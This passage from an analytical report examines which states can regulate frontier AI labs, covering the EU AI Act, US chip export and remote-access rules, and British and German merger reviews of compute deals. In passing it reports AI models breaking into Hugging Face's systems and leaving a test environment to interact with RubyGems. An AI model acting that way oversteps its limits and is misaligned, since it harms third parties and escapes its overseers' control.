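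The economic argument is stronger for Britain than for the EU, because a lab loses less by staying out of a smaller market. But neither argument is a strong objection to safety rules. Although the copying may be over before a model reaches the country, a dangerous model is still dangerous when it arrives, so a government that requires tests before release is regulating something that happens on its own territory.

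### Models that never leave the lab

A law triggered by sales may miss a model that only the lab's own staff use, even though such a model can still do harm. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Even models meant for release can spend a long time inside the lab first. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public.

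The Commission's guidance covers part of this gap. It treats a model as placed on the market if the provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing others with a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that screens a lab's European customers for fraud would probably count. A model that writes much of the code for the lab's next product might count, depending on how strictly one reads "essential". A model that researchers use only for experiments probably would not count. The Commission acknowledges that the guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

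Lawyers have found arguments in the AI Act both for and against covering a company's internal use of its AI. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, examines several arguments for coverage. For example, the Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include a company's "own use in the Union". It also applies to foreign providers and deployers when people in the EU use a system's output. Against coverage, Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Pistillo thinks these provisions can be read together coherently but leaves open whether the Act covers internal use.

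The first of these arguments would help little with a model kept abroad, as the example of the London lab shows. If the lab's staff use the model only in London, there is no own use in the Union, wherever the model was trained. The EU could base its authority on the model's output only if some of that output were used in the Union.

The Commission takes a broad view of its powers. It told Soares, the journalist who wrote *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that providers of advanced models have to manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the large pre-training run. This position works well if the lab eventually releases the model in Europe, because the AI Office can then ask what happened while the chips were running in Norway. It is weaker for a model that the lab never intends to release, since that model may have no provider as the Act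 defines the term.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market. Other lawyers think the research exemption in Article 2(8) puts all testing outside those powers, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test stops being exempt once the model breaks into another company's computers, and a lab could reply that an accidental break-in does not count as testing.

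The Commission has at least shown that it expects reports about such accidents. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required about an incident in May. OpenAI's models had left their testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

California avoids much of the problem because its law is triggered by training a model. SB 53, as quoted by Pistillo, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their frontier models. So a legislature can choose to cover unreleased models, but it needs some other link to the lab, most obviously that the lab is based in its territory. The London lab has that link to Britain, not the EU. The lab's own government usually has the best claim over a model that never leaves the lab, provided it has passed a suitable law.

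### An office with about 40 people for the most advanced models

The AI Office has few people for the work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 staff in July. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* had reported a similar number working on AI safety in June. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office now also supervises AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

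Staff numbers matter especially when training happens abroad, because officials who can't visit the machines have to find gaps and contradictions in the documents a lab sends them. This work requires people who understand how labs train models, and the labs compete to hire them too.

The Act reduces the Office's burden somewhat by requiring labs to run the tests and write the reports, so the Office can concentrate on checking them. The Office can also call on the Scientific Panel's 60 experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel through which people working with AI providers can report violations. An engineer's report that the lab skipped a test may be more useful than an inspection of the data centre. Still, Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most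 advanced models.

He compares the AI Office with the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They opened proceedings against X within months of the Act's main duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Their team was larger than the AI Office's and had experience from competition cases. On this precedent, the absence of fines by December 2026 is weak evidence of how strict the AI Office will be.

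Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office has enough legal power but needs more money, expertise and political support. More staff would help, but the court or the legislature would still have to decide whether the Act covers internal models.

### Labs that leave the market

A lab can also avoid most of the EU's requirements by not offering its models there. Whether it does so depends on what compliance costs and how much European customers pay. A lab that earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU would accept a lot of paperwork, but it might give up those customers if the EU demanded a change that made the model much worse everywhere else.

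Actual departures are hard to find. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports that Microsoft delayed the European launch of its AI assistant. Microsoft's concern was the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which labs can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that refuse the code must still comply with the Act, and Christoph expects them to receive more requests for information.

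The possibility that a lab will leave the EU weakens the EU's most severe sanction, an order to withdraw a model, because the order is no threat to a lab that is about to withdraw its model anyway. The order would also hurt Europeans who rely on the model. After Austria's complaint about the American order of June, the Commission would have to explain to the same users why it was now cutting them off itself. Labs know that the Commission would probably take that step only after a serious incident.

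A lab that leaves the EU market still has to obey its home government, and it gains less by leaving if other large markets have similar rules. But the EU loses its ability to find out about a model that could still harm people in Europe, for example by breaking into their computers. The Korean law seems better suited to that case because its reach depends on effects in Korea as well as on sales, but Korea would have the same trouble enforcing it against a lab with no business there.

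### The complaint that these laws regulate other countries' firms

ITIF's main complaint is that allied governments help Chinese companies by regulating American ones. It says that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours in a year complying with the Digital Markets Act, and that American companies have paid 83 per cent of all fines under EU data protection law while supplying only 10 per cent of the EU's imports of information and communications services. It also says that Australia, Japan, South Korea, the UK and others have proposed or adopted similar rules aimed at the same companies.

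Most of this evidence is about other laws. The comparison between fines and imports is also misleading, since large American companies often serve Europe through Irish subsidiaries, whose sales within the EU don't count as imports. The AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of turnover. The 7 per cent maximum that ITIF warns about is for banned uses of AI.

The AI Act's rules apply equally to a French, an American and a Chinese lab that offers a model in Europe, but they are harder to enforce against some labs than others. The EU can easily fine an American lab with European offices and customers. A Chinese lab that lets anyone download its model may have neither, and the EU can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. If the Commission enforces the Act only where enforcement is easy, the Act will burden American companies more than their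 Chinese rivals.

AI models also raise a problem of principle that most imported goods do not. A foreign slaughterhouse can follow European hygiene rules for the meat it sends to Europe and other rules for the rest, but a lab normally trains one large model for all its customers. If it leaves a French newspaper's articles out of the training data to satisfy the EU, the change also affects users in Texas, who had no vote on the AI Act. The lab could train a separate model for Europe, but for the largest models that would mean paying for a second training run.

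## The view that authority passes to the state behind the data centre's operator

A lab that leaves the European market escapes most of the AI Act, but it still needs machines to train on. Some writers therefore argue that real power over a lab lies with whichever government can give orders to the company that runs the data centre, or can set terms on the chips inside it. For the London lab, the US government can do both. It could order the operator's head office to close the lab's account, and engineers in the United States could do so over the network.

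An operator also knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long. Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators could keep records for governments, check what labs say about their use of compute, and enforce rules by cutting off labs that break them.

Power over an operator depends on its nationality, while power over chips depends on who designed or made them, so different states can hold the two powers. If the London lab moved to a Norwegian operator that used Nvidia chips, the US government could no longer give the operator orders, because it would not be an American company, but it could still set terms on the chips.

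### Who runs data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how much foreign compute US law can reach through American operators. They asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", then checked the sources by hand and filled gaps with ordinary searches. They left out the United States. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. Because few projects publish their chip counts, the researchers used investment as a rough measure of compute.

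| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five of the projects but almost half by value. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-operated share of investment at about 53 per cent, but that figure includes Chinese companies that operate in China. Without them, it is about 49 per cent.

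The researchers then estimated the total reach of US law. They took an industry estimate that 54 per cent of the world's compute is in the United States and added 48 per cent of the remainder, which gives 76 per cent. Using the 56 per cent figure for AI projects instead gives 80 per cent. Epoch AI's newer estimate of where AI compute is located raises the total to about 82 per cent, if American companies run 56 per cent of the compute outside the United States and China, and none in China.

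All these figures are uncertain because many operators are unknown. American companies' share of investment outside the United States could be anywhere from 48 per cent, if they ran none of the projects with unknown operators, to 84 per cent, if they ran all of them. Among projects with known operators, the American share is about 75 per cent. The wording of the search may also have favoured government-backed projects over ordinary commercial data centres, where American cloud companies are common.

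Some companies on the list have less control than others. The researchers treated Equinix as an operator by default, subject to a manual check, but it mainly rents space and power to companies that bring their own machines. It could switch off a customer's electricity but would know little about what the customer was computing.

The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before some very large projects. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, describes a May 2025 agreement that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year and build a five-gigawatt AI campus. A few projects of that size could change the national shares considerably.

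### The CLOUD Act and data held abroad

The US Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, while Microsoft was fighting an American warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. The Act requires communications and cloud providers subject to US jurisdiction to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

Suppose federal prosecutors suspected that the London lab had stolen code from an American rival. With a warrant, they could require the operator to hand over the lab's files from the servers in Norway, perhaps including its training logs or the model's weights.

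But the Act serves criminal investigations and does not allow a safety regulator to demand tests or stop a training run. It also gives prosecutors no new power to make an operator decrypt files, so if a lab keeps its own encryption keys, the operator could have little useful data to hand over. The data would go to American prosecutors, so the British regulator would learn nothing from it unless the United States shared it. The Act does, however, provide for agreements that let allied investigators request data directly from American companies.

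### Conditions on exported chips

American export law continues to apply to a chip after its first sale. The owner may need a US licence to send it to another country or to transfer it to someone else in the same country. Every AI project in the survey that disclosed its chips used American designs, so the law also applies to chips in many data centres that American companies don't run.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can attach conditions to a licence. According to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), it could have used these conditions to restrict what foreign data centres rent out, but historically it did not. In January 2026 it added such a condition for certain chips sold to China. The Federal Register text requires the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

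In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an opinion that its regulations did not cover the supply of computing power through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014 (Wiley Rein, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). A Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia. The Bureau took a similar view of foreigners who used software on an American server without downloading it, so its June 2026 order against Anthropic looks like a departure.

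### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country and the buyer. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Norway and Japan, would have had the easiest access. Most other countries would have faced caps, and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, would have remained shut out.

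The rule also limited how much compute American companies could place abroad. A cloud company could get a general authorisation instead of applying for a licence for each foreign data centre. In return, an American company had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States. It could put no more than a quarter outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group. An American operator with a million chips could have placed up to 500,000 in Norway but only 70,000 in India.

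These caps applied to operators, but the leading American labs rent from them, so the rule would have kept much of the labs' compute on American soil, where federal inspectors could reach it. It is the clearest example of a home state trying to keep its own labs' compute within reach, though that was not its main stated purpose. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the rule as an effort to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while letting buyers with good security have it.

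The rule was never put into practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, and no general cap on American companies' foreign compute appears to have replaced it.

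### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would let the government regulate renting as it regulates exporting. It would amend the 2018 export control statute so that the Commerce Department could regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, if the Secretary of Commerce finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The department could write rules and punish companies that break them, but the bill itself would not ban any rental.

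The bill is not law. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a Senate version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), in December 2025. The committee does not appear to have acted by early December 2026, and both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass one before its term ends on 3 January 2027. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate.

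The bill's sponsors have China in mind, but the text covers any foreign person, including the London lab. If the Secretary made the necessary finding, the department could require the lab to get a licence before using American chips in Norway, even if the operator were Norwegian. An American lab that rented the same chips would not be a foreign person, so the bill would add little to Washington's authority over American labs, except perhaps through their foreign employees.

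### The remote access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department acted without waiting for the Senate. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from its Bureau of Industry and Security, created a licence requirement that took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies even though the Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows the centre will provide a large amount of compute to a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau decides case by case. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence if it later starts selling that much compute to such a company. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online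 shops and social media companies.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each. About 750 Nvidia H100s would reach it. Those chips would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule covers rentals much smaller than those a leading lab needs. Morrison Foerster notes that operators must add up the compute in linked data centres, so they can't avoid the rule just by dividing a customer's work between two sites.

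Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the export control system. Its reasoning is close to the view that power follows the chips, since it says it wants to control "computing power, based on U.S. technology located in foreign data centers", whoever owns the building.

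The rule does not apply to data centres in the United States, because a chip that stays in the country has not been exported. A Chinese lab can therefore rent chips in Virginia without a licence, although a Japanese company would need one to rent it the same chips in Osaka. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that China gets about 13 per cent of its remote access to American chips from data centres in the United States. ByteDance seems to account for most of this. The centre expects it to rent the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American clouds by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. The bill in the Senate would let the department regulate these rentals too.

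The chip maker can also set its own terms. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China.

None of this affects the London lab at present, because it is not Chinese. The rule restricts who may use the chips and does not cover how a lab must test or secure its models. The Bureau could in principle grant a licence on condition that the customer allow tests of its model, which would be closer to supervising a lab, but it does not appear to have done so.

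### Tencent's rented chips in Osaka and Sydney

The best-known rental of this kind involved a Japanese operator. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Datasection, a cloud company in Tokyo, had contracts worth more than $1.2 billion with one large customer. People familiar with the deal identified the customer as Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, according to the newspaper's account as quoted in Zuhair's *China's Tencent Gains Access to the "Banned" NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 AI Chips*. Tencent dealt with Datasection through a third party. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, would not confirm it, saying "I don't say yes; I don't say no," as quoted by Asianet Newsable.

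Tan describes the deal as access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. The total seems right, but DIGITIMES reported that Datasection was buying 5,000 B200s and installing 10,000 of the newer B300s in Sydney. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* also mentions sites in both Osaka and Sydney, citing Barron's. So perhaps two thirds of the chips are in Australia, and Tencent rents only "a significant portion" of the total. Still, even the 5,000 B200s alone could reach the EU's threshold in under four weeks, at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier.

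Japan is both the operator's state and the host state for the chips in Osaka. With a suitable statute, it could inspect that site, make Datasection identify the customer behind the third party, or forbid the rental. But its AI Promotion Act of 2025 expects companies to cooperate with the government and sets no penalties. Australia has the power to inspect the chips in Sydney, so Japan would have to work through Datasection's head office.

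The United States is neither the host state nor the operator's state, and Barron's reported that the rental broke no American rule at the time. The only American link is the chips, but since November that has been enough for Washington to require a licence. The rule covers indirect access, so using a third party would not exempt Datasection, and the rental is more than forty times the threshold. If Datasection does supply Tencent with that much compute and wants to continue, it has to ask the American government for permission to serve a customer from its own building in Osaka. American officials could not enter the building, but they could stop Datasection from buying more chips.

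China's authority over the lab as Tencent's home state hardly depends on where the chips are, since Tencent's managers, many of its engineers and most of its customers are in China. Beijing could require Tencent to report on the training, submit the finished model for review or stop renting abroad. It already controls some of Tencent's hardware purchases. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* says that China's planning agency approves such server orders case by case. But Beijing could not keep the machines in Osaka running if Washington or Tokyo wanted them stopped.

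The case supports only part of the view. The United States gained a veto over the rental, though the only American company in the deal was the chip designer. Japan, the operator's own state, has not obviously gained any authority over Tencent. China kept its authority over Tencent as a company but lost the assurance that Tencent would have machines to train on.

A more recent deal involves an American operator as well as American chips. ChinaTechNews's *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to rent about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia from Oracle for five years. In this case, the United States could enforce a refusal directly against Oracle, at its headquarters in Texas, without having to threaten a foreign company's future supplies.

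### Resistance from allies and other host countries

Countries that host data centres may not accept this much American authority on their soil. Tan expects them to object that they lose revenue and customers because of American controls. The history of the Diffusion Rule gives this prediction some support. Allies protested against the rule before it was withdrawn, although companies such as Nvidia had also lobbied against it. Egan, who favours a large American role in supplying the world's compute, reports that even close allies have begun to call for compute from other sources.

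A host state such as Norway could forbid the data centre's staff to carry out an American order, or take over the site. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would usually have to negotiate with the host state over claims it makes through operators. So the operator's state has the most power when the host state agrees with it or doesn't care.

Laws that forbid companies to obey the American government have a poor record, however. Since 1996 the EU has had a "blocking statute" that bars European companies from complying with certain American sanctions. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many large European companies left Iran anyway, because access to the American market and banking system mattered more to them. An operator that needs Nvidia chips would face a similar choice and would probably obey the American government too.

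### A shift to Chinese chips

Operators could escape American terms by buying non-American chips. Tan warns that the cost of checking customers may push foreign data centres towards Chinese suppliers, and that American chips and technical standards could then be used less widely. Egan notes that China has put close to $100 billion into its chip industry through one state fund. If Tencent trained on Huawei chips in Malaysia, the United States would have no claim, and China would have authority over the lab and its hardware.

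This objection is stronger for the 2030s than for 2027. Tan acknowledges that Chinese companies have a severe shortage of AI chips to export, and Rogelberg quotes Konstantin Pilz, who helped produce the 13 per cent estimate, as saying of American chips that "it's still the best thing they can get their hands on". An allied lab would also have security reasons to avoid Chinese hardware. But controls give China a further reason to improve its own chips, so the power may not last as long if the United States uses it. Some of the people Tan describes wanted to save it for that reason, since the United States could surprise China with it only once.

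China can also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China responded with broad restrictions on rare earths, and both sides then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93 per cent of the world's supply of a type of magnet that American weapons manufacturers need. The US government may therefore have legal authority over a rental and still decide that using it would risk too much harm.

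A government can use its position to monitor a lab as well as to cut it off. Tan points out that US intelligence agencies can legally collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese lab on an American cloud may be easier to watch than one on its own machines. If Washington ends the rental to deny the lab compute, it loses this way of learning what the lab does with it.

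### Whether operators would obey

The new American rule requires a supplier or operator to act on what it knows about a customer, but customers can hide who they are or what they are doing. Tan mentions anonymous shell companies, concealed internet addresses and training runs spread over several clusters. Tencent's alleged use of a third party shows how ordinary such arrangements can be. The Bureau was already struggling to police physical chips, according to US government auditors whom Tan cites. Rogelberg reports that Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, is suspected of passing on at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

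American operators would probably obey a clear order from Washington, as Anthropic did in June. Their managers, bank accounts and most of their data centres are in the United States. A foreign operator could more easily refuse, because the main threat it faces is that it will get no more chips. A company that wants to keep selling the newest compute needs to keep Nvidia as a supplier, but one that expects to earn back its money from a single five-year contract might decide to keep its Chinese customer.

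## Does supplying compute give control over a lab? What competition regulators decided

A government can use a data centre operator to put pressure on a lab only if the lab depends on that operator. Competition regulators in Britain and Germany have studied this dependence in some detail because they review mergers. When Microsoft, Amazon and Google began supplying labs with both chips and money, the regulators had to decide whether the deals were partial takeovers.

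British and German competition regulators ruled on five deals between November 2023 and March 2025, including two that both countries reviewed. Every company involved was American except Mistral, a French lab, so both countries were judging contracts between foreign companies. Their decisions are the clearest record of allied regulators considering whether they have authority over such deals. The location of the chips did not affect the outcome of any compute case.

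The regulators could justify a review only if the supplier had enough influence over the lab and there was enough business in their own country.

| Deal | Regulator and date | Enough influence? | Enough local business? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Germany, November 2023 | Yes, since 2019 or 2021 | Not until 2023 |
| Microsoft and Mistral | UK, May 2024 | No | Not decided |
| Microsoft and Inflection | UK, 2024 | Yes | Yes |
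| Amazon and Anthropic | UK, September 2024 | Not decided | No |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | UK, November 2024 | No | Turnover too low; market share not decided |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Germany, November 2024 | Yes | No |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | UK, March 2025 | Influence since 2019, too old to review; no control | Not decided |

Only the British review of Microsoft and Inflection got past both questions. The regulator cleared that deal, which was about hiring staff, not supplying compute.

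### The British test

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, can refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation under the Enterprise Act 2002 if three conditions hold:

- One company has gained control of another, or a higher level of control than it had before.
- The second company's UK turnover exceeds a set amount, or the two companies together supply at least 25 per cent of some type of goods or services in the UK.
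- No more than four months have passed since the deal took place or its material facts came out, whichever is later.

British law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect another company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. The next is de facto control, the ability to decide that policy. The highest is a controlling interest, which normally means a majority of the votes. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial aims.

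A supplier can have material influence over a company without owning any shares in it. Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* explains that a commercial contract can be enough if it makes one company heavily dependent on the other. The CMA set out how this applies to compute in its first AI decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024). A compute contract can give the supplier material influence if the lab comes to depend on it so much that the supplier can sway the lab's commercial policy. Evidence of this would include exclusivity that "locks in" the lab and terms that restrict how the lab sells its own technology.

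MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* criticized the test as vague and broad enough to cast suspicion on almost any investment by a large technology company in an AI developer. That criticism was reasonable when there was only one decision, but the later decisions make the test more concrete. In them, the CMA looked at how much of its compute the lab bought from the supplier, whether the lab could buy elsewhere, whether it needed the supplier's consent for anything, and what the companies wrote about the relationship in internal documents.

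### Microsoft's exclusive contract with OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had invested more than $13 billion in total by the time of the British decision. For several years it was also OpenAI's only supplier of compute. Its formal rights as an investor were modest. It had no board seat, and its vetoes mostly covered matters that any large investor would want to protect. Any control Microsoft had over OpenAI therefore had to come from its money, its compute or its licence to OpenAI's technology.

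The CMA began investigating in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him four days later. During those four days, Microsoft hired Altman and offered jobs to any of his staff who wanted them. The CMA suspected that Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI had increased to de facto control.

In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in Altman's return. The board had not consulted Microsoft about dismissing him and told it less than an hour before the public announcement. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to resign. So Microsoft, which supplied all of OpenAI's compute and most of its money, could not stop the board from firing its chief executive, though it could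 help reverse the decision.

The CMA found stronger evidence of influence in the supply of compute, which gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure on OpenAI". The CMA removed most of the details from the published text at the companies' request. The remaining text shows that Microsoft's position had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some partners that used other clouds.

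An exclusive contract could have this effect. A lab that runs short of chips normally goes to another supplier, or at least threatens to, but OpenAI's contract required it to wait for Microsoft even as its need for compute grew rapidly. Microsoft also sold AI products that competed with OpenAI's, so the two companies did not always have the same interests.

In January 2025, with the investigation still open, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract. Microsoft gave up exclusivity over new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the first chance to supply it but could buy from others whatever Microsoft did not provide. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. This allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned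 to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres in the United States. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API business.

Two months later the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but could not determine OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had found new investors, obtained compute elsewhere and made deals with other companies, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. The CMA gave particular weight to the recent changes that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for compute. The case for de facto control was probably stronger before January, but the CMA did not say whether it would have found such control then.

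Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. By September 2024, when it had a restructuring to negotiate, OpenAI was giving examples of how Microsoft used "potential levers" over it. A finding against Microsoft might have helped OpenAI in those talks. Microsoft admitted to having had material influence since 2019, which the CMA could no longer review, but denied having control, which the CMA could still review. The CMA checked these accounts against internal documents from both companies, so its finding of high influence deserves more trust than either company's account.

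### Labs with more than one supplier

Microsoft's deal with Mistral was much smaller. Microsoft bought €15 million of convertible bonds in a €120 million issue, in which Nvidia also invested. If converted, the bonds would have given Microsoft less than 1 per cent of Mistral. Mistral also agreed to use Microsoft's cloud and to offer its best models there. But the CMA found that Microsoft would supply only a modest share of Mistral's compute, and that Mistral did not need its consent for business decisions. Mistral could also sell its models through other clouds, and was already doing so.

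The case against Google was stronger, but it failed for similar reasons. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, lent it money and supplied it with compute. Google also had a right to be consulted on significant business issues, but other investors had similar rights. Anthropic also bought compute from Amazon, and the CMA thought it had arranged its supplies to avoid depending on any one company. Internal documents showed that Anthropic and Google were in frequent contact, mostly about technical matters, but there was no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests.

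The CMA added that a supplier can have material influence even if its contract is not exclusive. This seems right, because a lab that is legally free to leave a supplier may be unable to find enough chips elsewhere, or its engineers may have spent years adapting their software to one company's hardware. An exclusive contract is still strong evidence of dependence, since it bars the lab from using other suppliers.

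Buying compute from both Amazon and Google does not protect Anthropic from the US government, which has authority over both companies. The CMA had no reason to consider this, because it was examining one company's influence over another. A finding that a lab is independent of its cloud supplier is therefore little evidence that the lab is independent of the United States.

If the London lab signed an exclusive contract with its American operator, the operator would gain commercial influence over the lab, and the lab would have no other supplier if the US government told the operator to stop serving it. A second contract with a Norwegian operator would help with both problems, provided that operator had enough chips and was free to use them.

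### Too little business in the country

Amazon had at least as close a relationship with Anthropic as Google did. It had invested $4 billion and become the lab's primary cloud provider, and Anthropic was to train future models on Amazon's own chips. Amazon could advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. According to the CMA's summary of the case, Amazon also had the right to hear first about any other company's attempt to take control of Anthropic and to make a counteroffer.

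The CMA accepted that arrangements of this kind could amount to material influence, but it never decided whether they did, because it would have lacked jurisdiction either way. *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) explains that Anthropic's UK turnover in the last financial year had not exceeded £70 million, the threshold at the time. The companies' combined share of a British market also fell short of 25 per cent under every definition the CMA tried.

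German law lets the national competition office, the Bundeskartellamt, review a deal that gives one company material competitive influence over another. The second company can have little revenue if the deal is worth more than €400 million, but it must have substantial operations in Germany. According to the law firm Noerr, Germany added this value threshold because digital companies are often valuable for their users and network effects before they earn much revenue.

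The Bundeskartellamt examined Microsoft and OpenAI first, and published its conclusion on 15 November 2023, two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* dates Microsoft's influence to 2019, or to 2021 at the latest, but OpenAI had no substantial activities in Germany until 2023. Microsoft's new investment in January 2023 might have counted as a new deal if it had strengthened the existing link, but the office found that it had not.

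A year later, the Bundeskartellamt looked at Inflection. Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's staff in March 2024 and had also acquired rights to use its technology. The Bundeskartellamt decided that this was in effect a takeover worth more than €400 million, but had to drop the case because too few Germans used Inflection's chatbot, Pi, according to its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024). The CMA found that it could review the same deal, but cleared it because Inflection was not a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter, according to the law firm Weil.

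A lab needs compute before it has a product or many customers, so its supplier may gain influence years before the lab does enough business in an allied country for the regulator there to act. This happened in the UK with OpenAI. In a footnote to its decision, the CMA explains that it did not investigate Microsoft's 2019 investment because the technology was at an early stage and OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK. When Microsoft told it about the larger investment in early 2023, the CMA saw no change in the level of influence and again did not investigate. By the time it opened its investigation, it was too late to review the influence gained in 2019, so it could only ask whether Microsoft's influence had since increased.

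The four-month limit is more flexible than it looks. Google's investments in Anthropic were widely reported in 2023, but the CMA did not write to Google about them until June 2024. It relied on a confidential side letter between the companies, which it had discovered during the Amazon inquiry. The companies signed a new version of the letter that August. Weil points out that a new or undisclosed side agreement might restart the four-month period for other partnerships too. That would help a regulator when a deal's terms were secret, but not when the influence had been public knowledge for years.

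A British headquarters does little to help meet the turnover test either. If the London lab sold its models only in the EU, it would have no UK turnover and no share of any British market, so the CMA could not use either test to review an exclusive contract with its American operator.

### Whether today's figures would change the answers

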